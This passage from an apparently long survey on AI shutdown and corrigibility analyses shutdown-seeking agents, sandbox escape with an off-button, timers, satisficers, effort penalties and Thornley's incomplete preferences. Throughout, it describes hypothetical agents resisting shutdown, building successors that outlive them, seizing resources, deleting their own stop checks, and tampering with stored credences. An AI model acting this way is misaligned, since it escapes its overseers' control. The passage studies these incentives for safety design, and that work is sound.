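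The agent can therefore never observe that its shutdown succeeded, but it can detect a failure without any extra work, by noticing that it is still running. If the button does nothing, the agent can press it again or try another one. The paperclip agent has no equally good way to tell whether it has failed.

The appeal to Descartes works only if shutdown ends the agent's existence, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge. But they also suggest defining shutdown as computing use below some threshold. An agent could meet that definition while still thinking very slowly, or be wrong about how much computing it is using. Even if shutdown does mean ceasing to exist, an agent can tell by introspection only that its own run of the program is still going, not whether a copy is running on another machine. If its goal covers copies, it has to look for them, and it could always have missed one. Goldstein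 and Robinson warn that an agent that regarded every similar system as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

Someone might also turn the agent back on. Goldstein and Robinson expect problems from an agent that wants only a temporary shutdown, since it might set up cyber defences to protect itself while it is off. They think an agent that wants to be off for good has less reason to entrench itself. A commenter on the draft thought instead that such an agent might want to disempower humanity before shutting down, in case people revived it later. Descartes's argument doesn't help the agent here, because it would be revived after it had stopped thinking.

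The agent has to take any precautions against a failed shutdown before it presses the button. Goldstein and Robinson discuss an agent that fears its one attempt will fail and that people will then never let it try again. Suppose its button works with probability 0.999. It could first seize control to make shutdown certain, but with probability $b$ people would stop it and keep it running. Seizing control is better only if $b$ is below 0.001, so the agent should almost certainly press the button instead. They add, on a reviewer's suggestion, that people who notice a takeover attempt can let the agent shut down. This may be the safest response once an attempt is under way, but an agent that expects it has no reason to fear a failed takeover, because $b$ is effectively zero.

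### Two enclosures and a button

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, pays more attention to what the agent might do before it presses the off-button. In his design, mentioned earlier, the system has useful work as a secondary goal. It sits in a sandbox inside a stronger outer enclosure, with a simple, fast and reliable off-button between the two. The designers deliberately make the sandbox weak enough that a system with any ability that would worry them can break out of it. If they fear that the system will manipulate people, for example, they could let it open the sandbox by solving puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than real manipulation. A system that can't get out does its useful work through a restricted channel such as text messages.

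Conitzer suggests that a system that got out might not press the button right away. It might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure that it really had been shut down, or rearrange the world so that its plan, or a backup plan, couldn't fail. He would therefore ask it to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, although he admits that this is hard to specify. A preference for speed can make such precautions not worth the delay. If each minute of delay multiplies the value of being off by 0.99, an agent whose button works with probability 0.999 shouldn't spend even one minute making sure that the button will work.

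He also insists that the button must actually end the agent. If the agent survived the press, it might acquire resources to confirm that the press had registered, or press repeatedly to be sure. The wording of the goal also matters, because an agent that wants to press the button may find a way to do so without shutting down, and one that wants to shut down may do so by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

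The agent may also wonder whether the whole setup is part of a simulation. Conitzer asks what it would do in that case but leaves the question open. As with the coffee robot, this doubt gives the agent a reason to delay shutting down only if it can affect the world outside the simulation.

The agent may also suspect that other AI systems are in the same position. On some theories of rational choice, an agent should consider what its choice indicates about the choices of similar agents. It might then put off its own shutdown to help the others shut down, because if it helps them, they are probably helping it too. Conitzer thinks that giving the agent the goal of shutting down without help from other AI systems might prevent this.

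He ends with an informal theorem. He describes each system by a capabilities vector, which is a list of scores for its various abilities. Suppose that for every dangerous vector $\vec c$ there is another vector $\vec a$, lower in every score, such that:

1. Any system with at least the abilities in $\vec a$ can break out of the inner enclosure.
2. Developers at some point try out a system with a vector $\vec b$ between $\vec a$ and $\vec c$, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
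3. That system immediately breaks out and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop creating stronger AI.

So nobody ever creates a system with the dangerous vector $\vec c$, because the developers would have tried the weaker system first, it would have shut itself down, and they would have stopped there.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and says the exercise is meant to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof. The third rules out the problem discussed in this section, since a system that stays on to make sure of its shutdown doesn't press immediately. The second is more demanding than it looks, because $\vec b$ can't exceed $\vec c$ in any score. If a dangerous system scores 9 for hacking and 1 for persuasion, an earlier trial of a system that scores 5 for both doesn't count. *The Law of Stop* objects to the fourth, arguing that no engineer can guarantee what developers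 will do after a shutdown. Conitzer shares that worry and can imagine developers strengthening the inner enclosure each time a system gets out, which would defeat the enclosure's purpose.

### Insurance against a failed switch

A robot with a shutdown timer faces a large penalty for running past its deadline, so it has a similar reason to make sure it is off, even though it doesn't value being off in itself. A commenter on the timer proposal argued that an agent that can't be completely sure it is off has a strong incentive to keep some influence over the world after its deadline. For example, it might leave behind another system with orders to switch it off if its own switch fails.

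The proposal's author replied that the agent needs no insurance if it has a plan that is certain to shut it down, as the proof assumes, and that doesn't interfere with the task. The commenter answered with Cromwell's rule, under which a robot can't be certain that its switch will work, and pointed to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, the source of the broomstick example.

Without that certainty, the proof still gives a slightly weaker result. Suppose that even the safest plan leaves the robot running at the deadline with probability $\varepsilon$, and that a robot that is still running pays the penalty $K$ once. By the same inequality as for a doubtful clock, an optimal robot is then off in time with probability at least

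$$1-\frac1C-\varepsilon.$$

If the switch might fail, the robot also has a reason to guard against that failure, because removing the risk $\varepsilon$ is worth up to $\varepsilon K$. The table shows this value for the laundry robot, which has 10 units of task reward at stake, if its switch fails one time in a million.

| $C$ | Penalty for running late | Chance of running late is at most | Removing $\varepsilon$ is worth up to |
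|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.100001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.000002 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 0.000001001 | 10,000 |

At $C=10$, the robot would give up about six thousandths of a second of folding to eliminate the risk. At $C=1{,}000{,}000$, it would give up all ten minutes. Raising the penalty further barely improves the guarantee, because the switch itself is now the main source of risk, but the value of insurance keeps growing in proportion to $C$. A designer should therefore keep $C$ well below $1/\varepsilon$.

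A long penalty period has the same drawback, although it helps when clocks fail. If a broken switch would leave the robot running through 1,000 penalised minutes, removing $\varepsilon$ is worth up to 1,000 times as much, and the guarantee weakens to $1-1/C-1000\varepsilon$. The robot also gains a reason to stop anyone from turning it back on during that time.

The timer's author guessed that, with a moderate penalty, insurance would be worth too little to justify building a successor agent (another system that can act after the robot has stopped). The commenter replied that a robot that has finished its task with half a day to spare will take whatever small gains are left. The commenter is right if building a successor uses up nothing the robot values and carries no risk. But a successor is complicated and could go wrong, perhaps by keeping the robot running. If the robot thinks the chance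 of that is above one in a million, the successor is more dangerous to it than the switch.

The robot may also have simpler precautions. Because it will notice if the switch fails, it can press early to leave time for a repair. If a repair takes two minutes and always works, pressing two minutes early sacrifices 2 units and removes the risk, which is worthwhile at $C=1{,}000{,}000$ but not at $C=10$. A robot with this option won't sacrifice more than 2 units for a successor. A second switch that fails independently of the first is better still, because it cuts $\varepsilon$ to one in a trillion. At $C=1{,}000{,}000$, this reduces the value of any further precaution from 10 units to 0.00001.

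These precautions don't help if the reward rule counts the robot as still running when it freezes with its power on, or when a copy of it runs elsewhere. A frozen robot can't press a second switch. The case for a successor is strongest in these situations, so a designer who wants to weaken that case should start with failures the robot couldn't notice or repair.

### Successors with other jobs

An agent may create successors even if it has no doubts about its own shutdown. The timer penalises the robot for running late but doesn't penalise anything the robot has built. One commenter suggested that the ten-minute laundry robot could build a long-lived system to gather resources, and promise those resources to someone who helps with the folding now. The person who proposed the timer agreed that the design doesn't prevent this.

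Shutdown-seeking agents raise a similar problem. If people will let an agent shut down only after it has produced enough paperclips, it may build helpers that make paperclips and don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson aren't very worried, because the agent would have the same difficulty controlling its helpers as people have controlling AI, and would have the same reason to make them shutdown-seeking. A commenter objected that the agent needs its helpers to be safe only by its own standards. It could control them until people let it shut down, and what they did afterwards wouldn't affect its goal. This seems right for an agent that cares only about its own shutdown, unless the helpers might later revive it.

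*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) specifies that an agent must not build sub-agents that nobody can shut down, and that any successor must keep the original's shutdown behavior. It argues that an agent of its proposed design would have an incentive to comply, because the agent would protect the reward function that contains the shutdown rule. The argument assumes, among other conditions, that the agent's ordinary reward gives it no explicit incentive to manipulate the shutdown button.

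### What an agent learns from surviving

The value of $\varepsilon$ comes from the agent's beliefs, and an agent can observe that it has survived but not that it has died. AIXI, the idealised learner that Martin and colleagues studied, becomes more confident that it will survive the longer it lives. For example, if a risky environment kills the agent with probability $L$ at each step and a safe one is otherwise identical, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by $1-L$.

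Suppose a robot thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe room or in a risky one that has a 10% chance of destroying it each minute. If it survives for twenty minutes, it will put the chance that it is in the risky room at about 11%, and its chance of being destroyed in the next minute at about 1%. If it is in fact in the risky room, that second chance is still 10%. But the robot hasn't reasoned badly. If 500 robots start in each kind of room, all 500 in the safe rooms and about 61 in the risky ones survive for twenty minutes, so about 11% of the survivors are in risky rooms.

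The agent can learn that it would survive a risk only by taking that risk. In an example from Martin and colleagues, an agent that never jumps off a cliff may go on believing that the jump would kill it. Similarly, a robot that has never pressed its off-switch learns nothing about whether the switch works, however long it has been running. It also cannot fully test the switch without risking the end of its own work.

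The agent can learn from temporary shutdowns, though. A robot that wakes and sees that the wall clock has jumped eight hours has good evidence that its switch worked. Records of other robots with the same switch would also help, but they reduce the doubt slowly. If the robot starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the probability it assigns to the next shutdown failing is $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ shutdowns without a failure. It needs about a million successful shutdowns to bring that probability down to one in a million.

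An unreliable button is a particular problem for an agent that wants to be off. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that each press has a 50% chance of working, and gives a 1% chance that the button never works. After seven presses with no effect, it is only about 44% sure that the button works at all. Even if the button does work and the agent was just unlucky, it now has much more reason to look for another way to shut down. This is a good argument for the very reliable button in Conitzer's design.

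Martin and colleagues also suggested a tripwire that needs no button. An agent with negative rewards would seek its own death and destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They called the idea tentative and warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Goldstein and Robinson cite this work as a possible remedy for an agent that comes to care about the button instead of the shutdown.

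The tripwire depends on how one interprets the probability missing from the agent's predictions. Martin and colleagues treat it as the chance of death, but Hutter, one of the three, has since questioned this. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. A hypothesis may simply fail to predict what comes next, and they consider treating the missing probability as total ignorance instead.

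This can change the result for an agent that assumes the worst about whatever it can't predict. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst it can imagine in the gap is 0 at every step. Death has the same value, so the agent behaves as before. If its rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst is −1 at every step, so the agent will avoid the gap instead of seeking it. The tripwire will then fail unless the designers explicitly include being off as a state with a reward of 0.

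## Can the goal be written so that the checking ends?

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will make every check that raises its score, even slightly. A designer could try to end the checking by telling the agent to accept a good enough result, lowering its score for effort, giving the task a time limit, or having the agent ignore very small doubts. The agent still decides for itself when to stop, but it has a different goal or a different way of choosing actions.

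### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for an acceptable result instead of the best possible one. An agent can satisfice in its utility function or in its decision rule, but only satisficing in the decision rule can end the checking. The coffee robot has a satisficing utility function, since coffee on the desk scores 1 and nothing scores higher. It keeps checking because it still maximises its chance of scoring 1. An expected-utility satisficer instead accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold.

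Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because its expected number is then 9. A commenter contrasts this agent with one that maximises a capped utility, in which paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing. For that agent, a 90% chance of ten paperclips is worth only 8.1, so it has a reason to go on checking. But the cap also guards against long shots. The uncapped satisficer would also be content with a plan that has a $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips, since the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly end up with none.

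A designer can use both a cap and a threshold. If the agent counts at most nine paperclips and accepts any plan worth 8 or more, it stops once it has a plan worth 8.1 and rejects the gamble. The coffee robot already has a cap, so it needs only the threshold.

The robot that starts with credence 0.99 in success can make independent checks that each catch nine failures in ten. If its threshold is 0.995, its credence starts out too low, but one clean check raises it to about 0.999 and the robot can stop, even if further checks are free. The table shows how many clean checks other thresholds require. The last column covers the earlier robot whose 0.01 chance of failure includes a 0.002 chance of a flaw that its usual equipment can never reveal.

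| Threshold | Clean checks needed if they are independent | Clean checks needed with the hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9975 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9995 | 2 | Never satisfied |
| 0.99995 | 3 | Never satisfied |

With the hidden flaw, the robot's credence never rises above about 0.998, however often it checks. A threshold of 0.9995 therefore makes it seek new instruments, which the threshold was meant to prevent. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of trial-and-error learning, where exploration doesn't settle if the satisfaction level is too high. It also examines agents that adjust the level based on what they observe. Adjusting the threshold would help the robot with the flaw, but a robot that sets its own threshold might also lower it to avoid work.

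### Being certain enough without knowing it

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the worry that an agent required to achieve its goal with probability $p$ can never be fully certain that it is $p$ certain, so it might start checking that instead, and then check the check. The post answers that the agent only needs to be $p$ certain and doesn't need to know that it is.

A thermostat cuts the heating when its reading reaches 20 degrees, without first forming a view about the reading. A program can likewise stop when its stored credence reaches 0.995. One commenter on the puzzle suggests that an agent unsure of its own probabilities could stop once only a small fraction $f$ of its probability distribution lies below $p$. This rule may require more evidence, but the agent still only has to compare two numbers.

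The regress comes back if the agent treats the comparison as one more fact about the world that it has to get right. Where the designer puts the comparison can also matter. Another commenter considers adding a line to the agent's main loop that ends the program once the credence passes $p$, while the agent remains a maximiser in every other respect. That works if the agent doesn't know about the line and can't rewrite itself. An agent that knows about the line and can rewrite itself has a reason to delete it. In the example with independent checks, the chance of an undetected failure after one clean check is about 0.001, so a maximiser would delete the line if the value of catching that failure were greater than what it lost by deleting the line. A true satisficer has no reason to delete it, because a credence of 0.999 is enough to meet its goal.

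### What a threshold permits

A satisficer is allowed to stop at its threshold but doesn't have to. Suppose the coffee robot has reached 0.995 and can either switch off now or first make up to 100 more checks. All 101 plans meet the threshold. If it picks one at random, it has less than a 1% chance of switching off now, and on average it makes 50 unnecessary checks. Yudkowsky's broomstick could likewise keep adding buckets of water, since the cauldron stays full even when the workshop floods.

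*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) models a satisficer that chooses at random in this way. In one example there are three outcomes, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent accepts anything worth at least 3. The probability that it picks from a given pair of outcomes is 1 if the third is worth 0 and one half otherwise, which averages to two thirds over the six possible orders. A satisficer therefore tends to pick from the larger set of outcomes, much as a maximiser with an unknown goal does. If gaining resources makes more outcomes available, that tendency favors gaining resources.

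The result depends on the agent having no other way to choose among acceptable plans. A commenter on the termination puzzle proposes that the agent prefer "do nothing" or "self-destruct" whenever they are good enough. The robot would then fetch the coffee, because doing nothing at nine o'clock leaves the desk empty, and switch off as soon as switching off passes the threshold. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the highest chance of success. The commenter sees a weakness in this fallback, because an agent below its threshold has a reason to turn itself into an optimiser.

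*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more developed proposal. The designer gives the agent a set of acceptable results instead of something to maximise. In the paper's example, a shopping trip should bring back ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At every step the agent calculates which expected totals it could still reach after each action. It then picks actions, at random if necessary, so that the expected totals stay within the set, and works out a new set to aim for in the next state. Because many actions usually fit, it can choose among them by other criteria, such as caution.

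For the coffee robot, the set could require a success probability of at least 0.95 and an expected number of checks of at most two. That still allows a one in a thousand chance of 2,000 checks, so the designer would want the criterion for choosing among plans to rule out that kind of risk. A bigger difficulty is that Dima and colleagues assume the agent always sees exactly which state it is in, so it is never unsure whether the cup is there. To use the method for a robot that can be unsure, the designer would have to include the robot's credences in its state and model how each check changes them.

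### Will a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong doubts that a satisficer which can rewrite itself will remain one. For any utility function $U$,

$$E(U\mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists})\;\ge\;E(U\mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}),$$

apart from special cases such as other agents punishing maximisers. This is because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If a satisficer has a complicated plan that would meet its target, it could also meet the target by becoming a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan. For an agent that finds rewriting itself easy, that may be the simpler route.

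The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is at least as good, and a satisficer doesn't care about doing better than its target. But there are cases where it can't reach the target any other way. In one that a commenter invented, Sally the Satisficer, who has a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected number is therefore

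$$\tfrac12\times 8+\tfrac12\times 9=8.5,$$

which is too low. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself.

Sally's trouble comes from choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 and remain a satisficer. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans this way would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. That is true when only the best strategy reaches the target. When several do, the agent can still use its tie-breaking rule to choose among them, as another commenter pointed out. A coffee robot with a threshold of 0.995 needs a single clean check and is far from Sally's position. One that has to reach 0.9995 with a flawed camera is much closer.

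The robot could also reach its threshold by building a maximiser to help. The helper might carry on after the robot had switched itself off, and the robot's threshold wouldn't stop it. A designer might try to keep the robot interested in the future by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the threshold. In reply to a similar suggestion, Armstrong said the agent would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached that level, because its expected utility can't fall if no information arrives. The owner wants the robot to turn itself off, but not to blind itself halfway across the office with a hot cup.

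A later post, *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, describes an agent that won't directly make itself a maximiser. This "doubly bounded satisficer" wants its expected utility to lie between two limits $q$ and $r$, and a maximiser might overshoot $r$. In one of the post's examples the agent will see two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and receive whichever it chooses. It could follow the rule "take the higher if both are above one half, and otherwise choose at random", which matches no natural utility function. (The post puts the expected result at 19/48, but it should be 25/48, since the higher of two numbers that are both above one half averages 5/6. The point survives if the limits move accordingly.)

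Suppose the coffee robot's chance of success must stay between 0.95 and 0.995. At 0.99 it is within those limits. Checking, and repairing if needed, would raise its chance to 0.999, so the robot is forbidden to do it, though an ordinary satisficer would be free to. The drawback is that a robot that starts at 0.999 is too reliable and has to spoil the coffee about four times in a thousand to get down to 0.995. The post doesn't claim that the design is useful, and adds that such an agent may prefer not to receive information if it can't modify itself first.

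### A goal that mentions credence

So far the goal has been coffee, and the threshold has been part of the decision rule. It would be a mistake to make the credence itself the goal by rewarding the robot for being at least 0.995 sure of success, because the robot would then have a reason to choose evidence that raises its confidence, whether or not that evidence is reliable.

Suppose the robot's credence is 0.99 and it has time for one check but not for a repair. A perfect inspection comes out clean with probability 0.99. A poor one that catches only 51% of failures comes out clean with probability 0.9949, and a clean result still lifts the robot's credence just above the 0.995 threshold. The robot therefore prefers the poor inspection. If it updates honestly, it can't choose a much worse one, because a clean result from an inspection that catches only half of failures would leave its credence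 just below the threshold. But if it can edit its memory or the stored credence, it can reach any credence without an inspection. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* warned about this and called it wireheading.

Putting the threshold back in the decision rule removes the incentive to change the stored number. A robot whose goal is coffee judges the plan "change the stored number to 1" by its present beliefs, which put the chance of coffee under that plan at 0.99. That is too low, while a proper check followed by any necessary repair gives 0.999. This protects the robot when it compares plans, but not if a fault has already changed the stored number, because the robot will then find stopping acceptable whether or not there is coffee on the desk.

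### Charging for effort

People rarely recount their paperclips all night, partly because they have other things to do. Gallow makes the general point in *Instrumental Divergence* with the example of becoming a billionaire. The money might well help with Gallow's ends, but Gallow would rather have the time it would take to get it. On this view, a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. We therefore can't assume that an agent will or won't mind checking without assuming something about its desires, and a designer who wants it to mind has to write that into the goal.

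One comment on the termination puzzle suggests the goal "make 32 paperclips, and halt as quickly as possible". The machine would keep verifying until the benefit of halting outweighed its remaining uncertainty. Suppose that fetching the coffee takes 20 minutes, each check takes one minute, and the robot loses $c$ for every minute it runs. It fetches the coffee only if $20c$ is less than the 0.99 it expects to gain, which means $c$ must be below about 0.05. It skips the third check if $c$ is above 0.00009, which is what that check is worth. If $c$ is between these limits, the robot fetches the coffee and checks at most twice. The upper limit is 550 times the lower one, so the designer doesn't need to set $c$ precisely.

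The range is narrower for longer jobs. If the work takes 1,000 minutes, $c$ has to be below about 0.001 or the robot won't start, and at 10,000 minutes hardly any of the range is left. A designer could avoid this by penalizing only the time after the robot first believes the work is done, but the robot would then have a reason to delay forming that belief.

A fixed budget ends the checking, but only when the budget runs out. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats resource budgets, delegation and decisions to terminate as cases of one problem, in which an agent allocates bounded resources to a goal. Another comment on the puzzle proposes that the machine use only a given amount of resources to make its 32 paperclips with the highest available confidence. If the coffee robot has the resources for 40 checks and gains nothing by leaving some unused, it makes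 all 40, although the last one adds about $10^{-41}$ to its chance of success.

The robot can also be unsure whether its meter is accurate. If the rule is that it must never exceed the budget, no action is completely safe, because by Cromwell's rule the robot must always assign some probability to having already overspent. The designer has to allow a small probability of overspending or penalize the expected excess. Rereading the meter uses some of the same budget, so this kind of checking at least tends to limit itself.

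Perhaps the smallest change is a tie-breaker that makes the agent choose the plan that uses the least energy when several are equally good. This can greatly change how a satisficer behaves, because it treats every plan above its threshold as equally good. With a threshold of 0.995, the robot stops after one check if that check finds no problem. The tie-breaker has almost no effect on a maximiser, because when checks carry no penalty, each further check scores slightly higher than stopping, so there is never a tie. The tie-breaker also needs some limits, since the plan for getting coffee that uses the least energy may be to take it from the next desk.

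One commenter would rather give the machine a sense of boredom, so that it eventually stops checking and does something else. But a robot that gets bored with checking its camera may start looking for new sensors, which is more worrying.

### Who pays for the helpers?

An effort penalty that counts only the agent's own effort gives it a reason to delegate. Suppose the coffee robot incurs a penalty of 0.0005 for each check. Its best plan is to check twice, which raises its expected utility by 0.0099 and incurs a total penalty of 0.001, for a net gain of 0.0089. Now suppose it can build a helper for a penalty of 0.00005, and the helper can check and repair forever without any further penalty to the robot. Building the helper gives a net gain of up to 0.01 minus 0.00005, or 0.00995. The robot will therefore build the helper before making any checks and then switch itself off, so it may look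 restrained even though the helper keeps checking.

This advantage disappears if the robot is also charged 0.0005 for each check its helper makes. A robot that has already made two checks then gains nothing by having a helper make a third. But it is hard to define a helper. A commenter on the termination puzzle notes that a machine told to stop only the machines it programs could influence a person to build another machine. If the machine is responsible for everything it has affected indirectly, that includes everyone in the same universe.

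A designer could penalize the robot for how much more energy everyone uses because of its actions than they would have if it had done nothing. This would include energy used by a colleague it persuades or a helper it builds. The penalty should count only increases, because otherwise the robot could reduce it by turning off the heating. The penalty also depends on the robot's estimate of its effects, so it will be too small if the robot wrongly thinks its helper will stop after one check.

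### The quart of milk

Gallow describes a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia has no need to improve its own mind, hoard resources or develop new technology, and doing so would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

According to an online reply to Gallow, Sia would indeed fetch the milk first, but might then convert the Earth into computing equipment to confirm the delivery. Both claims can be true because they concern different times. Suppose that milk delivered after $t$ minutes is worth $0.99^t$. Before the delivery, each minute of preparation lowers the value by 1%. Afterwards, further delay doesn't reduce the value of milk that has already arrived. If there is a 0.01 chance that something went wrong, Sia can still gain by finding out and making a second trip. Suppose the milk arrives at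 minute 10, a one-minute check catches nine failures in ten, and another trip takes ten minutes. The check is then worth $0.009\times 0.99^{21}$, or about 0.0073. Delaying the check lowers its value, but never to zero.

Wanting the milk soon therefore differs from wanting to finish soon. If the goal were to deliver the milk and halt as soon as possible, every check would delay the halt, so Sia would have the same reason to stop as the coffee robot that is penalized for each minute it takes.

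The reply instead recommends limiting the task in both scale and time, as in "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes". Once the ten minutes are over, the milk has either arrived in time or not, and nothing the agent discovers can change that. The agent can no longer repair a failure, so over-verification should end there. This works only if the agent accepts that the time is up. An agent that doubts its clock may keep checking unless there is a penalty for running late.

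Within the ten minutes, Sia can keep checking as long as there is time for a repair, which with a spare carton in the hall means almost until the end. This is little cause for alarm when the goal only involves milk. But the reply also offers making a million paperclips "today" as a safe goal, and an agent that finishes them in the morning can spend the rest of the day checking. The deadline also doesn't limit how much equipment the agent can use. If it could take over a thousand computers in a minute to help it check, nothing in its goal would give it a reason not to.

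More surprisingly, a yearly quota is safe too, according to the reply. If an agent has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year, seizing the world's resources for a recount could provoke resistance or cause a disaster that interferes with the next year's paperclips. After thousands of recounts, such interference would be more likely than a remaining mistake.

The argument works if the benefit of seizing resources lasts only a year. Suppose ordinary checking leaves a 0.00001 chance of a miscount each year, and seizing a factory to make better inspection equipment would remove that chance but carry a one in a million risk that people respond by ending production for good. If the agent expects to work for 50 years, the expected loss from seizing the factory is 0.00005 quotas. Preventing a miscount in a single year gains only 0.00001 quotas, so the equipment isn't worth the risk. But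 if the agent can keep the factory and use it every year, the benefit is $50\times 0.00001$, or 0.0005 quotas. That is ten times the expected loss, so the agent should seize the factory.

A yearly goal also fits badly with shutdown. An agent that expects 50 more quotas has much more to lose by shutting down than one that has just delivered some milk. If the designer ends the series after a fixed number of years, the agent has no later quota to protect in the last year, so the deterrent disappears just when the agent is supposed to stop.

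### Ignoring small doubts

Whether any of these penalties stops the checking depends on what is at stake. A penalty of 0.0005 per check deters a robot whose coffee is worth 1, but not one whose task is worth a billion. An agent could instead ignore any possibility whose probability is below some cut-off, whatever its value. With a cut-off of 0.0005, the coffee robot stops after two clean results, whether the coffee is worth 1 or a billion, because the chance of a failure is about 0.001 after the first and about 0.0001 after the second.

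This needn't break Cromwell's rule, because the robot keeps its small credence in failure and ignores it only when choosing what to do. If it later sees a colleague carrying the cup away, the credence rises above the cut-off and affects its choices again.

The rule would help with several earlier problems. A cut-off of 0.002 would stop the folding robot with credence 0.001 that its clock was a week fast. A robot with a one in a million chance that its off-switch fails would see no reason to build a successor, even under an enormous penalty for running late. The rule wouldn't help a robot with good reason to think that 99 mornings in 100 are simulated, because that doubt isn't small.

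Philosophers disagree about whether ignoring small probabilities can be rational. Doing so is most appealing in cases like the $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips. An agent that will always accept a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize can move step by step from a near-certain good to a tiny chance of an enormous one. To avoid that, it has to refuse at some step. But a cut-off of one in a thousand looks arbitrary, because the agent would give full weight to a 0.0011 chance of a broken cup and none to a 0.0009 chance of losing the whole building.

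Whether the agent keeps checking can also depend on how it divides up the possibilities. Suppose the chance that the coffee is missing is 0.01, made up of 100 different mishaps with a chance of 0.0001 each. If the cut-off lies between those two numbers, an agent that considers the mishaps one by one ignores them all, while one that adds them up first keeps checking. The outcomes of a bounded task divide naturally into success and failure, so the designer can apply the cut-off to failure as a whole.

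Side effects are harder to handle. A robot that ignores risks below one in 1,000 will leave a heater on if the chance of starting a fire is only one in 2,000. If this happens on 1,000 mornings, the chance of at least one fire is about 39%. A robot that plans all 1,000 mornings together would notice this. But if 1,000 robots each work for one morning and then switch off for good, none faces a risk above its cut-off, and only the person who sends them out can add up the risks.

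The designer could apply the cut-off only to doubts about whether the task is finished, and give possible harms their full weight. That seems reasonable for a cup of coffee. But if the cup holds a patient's medicine, an unfinished task could harm the patient, and the owner may well want the robot to check again.

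## Can stopping be made independent of what the agent believes?

A wall timer that cuts the robot's power at noon ends its run whatever the robot believes about the coffee, the time or the office. Before noon, though, a robot that knows about the timer and would gain from running longer has a reason to get round it, for instance by charging a spare battery. If it has already fetched the coffee and only a 0.01 doubt remains, it will give up very little to charge the battery. If it is still queuing at the café at 11:55, nearly the whole value of the task depends on staying on, so it will give up much more.

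An outside cut-off may therefore be enough for a system like MuZero, which can't interfere with it. For more capable agents, several proposals are meant to ensure that the agent gains nothing by interfering.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley's solution to the shutdown problem is to give agents preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths (Thornley 2025, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. "Preference" here describes only behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

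Suppose the coffee robot could run for ten minutes or twenty. At either length, it prefers delivering hot coffee to cold. But it chooses at random between cold coffee after ten minutes and hot coffee after twenty, and it does the same if the coffee after twenty minutes is cold. No set of utility numbers fits this pattern, because cold coffee after ten minutes would need the same utility as both twenty-minute options, and the robot prefers one of those to the other. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

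The theorems that make the shutdown problem look hard assume complete preferences. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life and a long one, even a slight improvement to the long one will make the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. Thornley's agent doesn't come to prefer the long life, however much it improves.

Thornley argues that this agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. He relies on Cromwell's rule, under which a competent agent gives every length some probability whatever it does. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore both lotteries over the same set of lengths, and the agent can prefer one to the other. Thornley then adds the condition that an agent which lacks a preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability among them, just as someone equally happy with any prize on a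 wheel has no reason to bribe the person spinning it. He proves that the agent is then neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late |
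|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |

An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. The neutral agent compares the options separately at each length and finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both, so it allows shutdown.

Often one option is better at one length and worse at another. For these cases, Thornley adds further conditions on the agent's preferences and derives a stronger result. Let $X_l$ be what option $X$ offers if the agent's life has length $l$, and let $u_l$ be its utility function for lives of that length. The agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ whenever

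$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)>\sum_l u_l(Y_l).$$

Within each length, the agent maximises expected utility, but it ignores how likely each length is. The designer sets the relative weight of each length during training.

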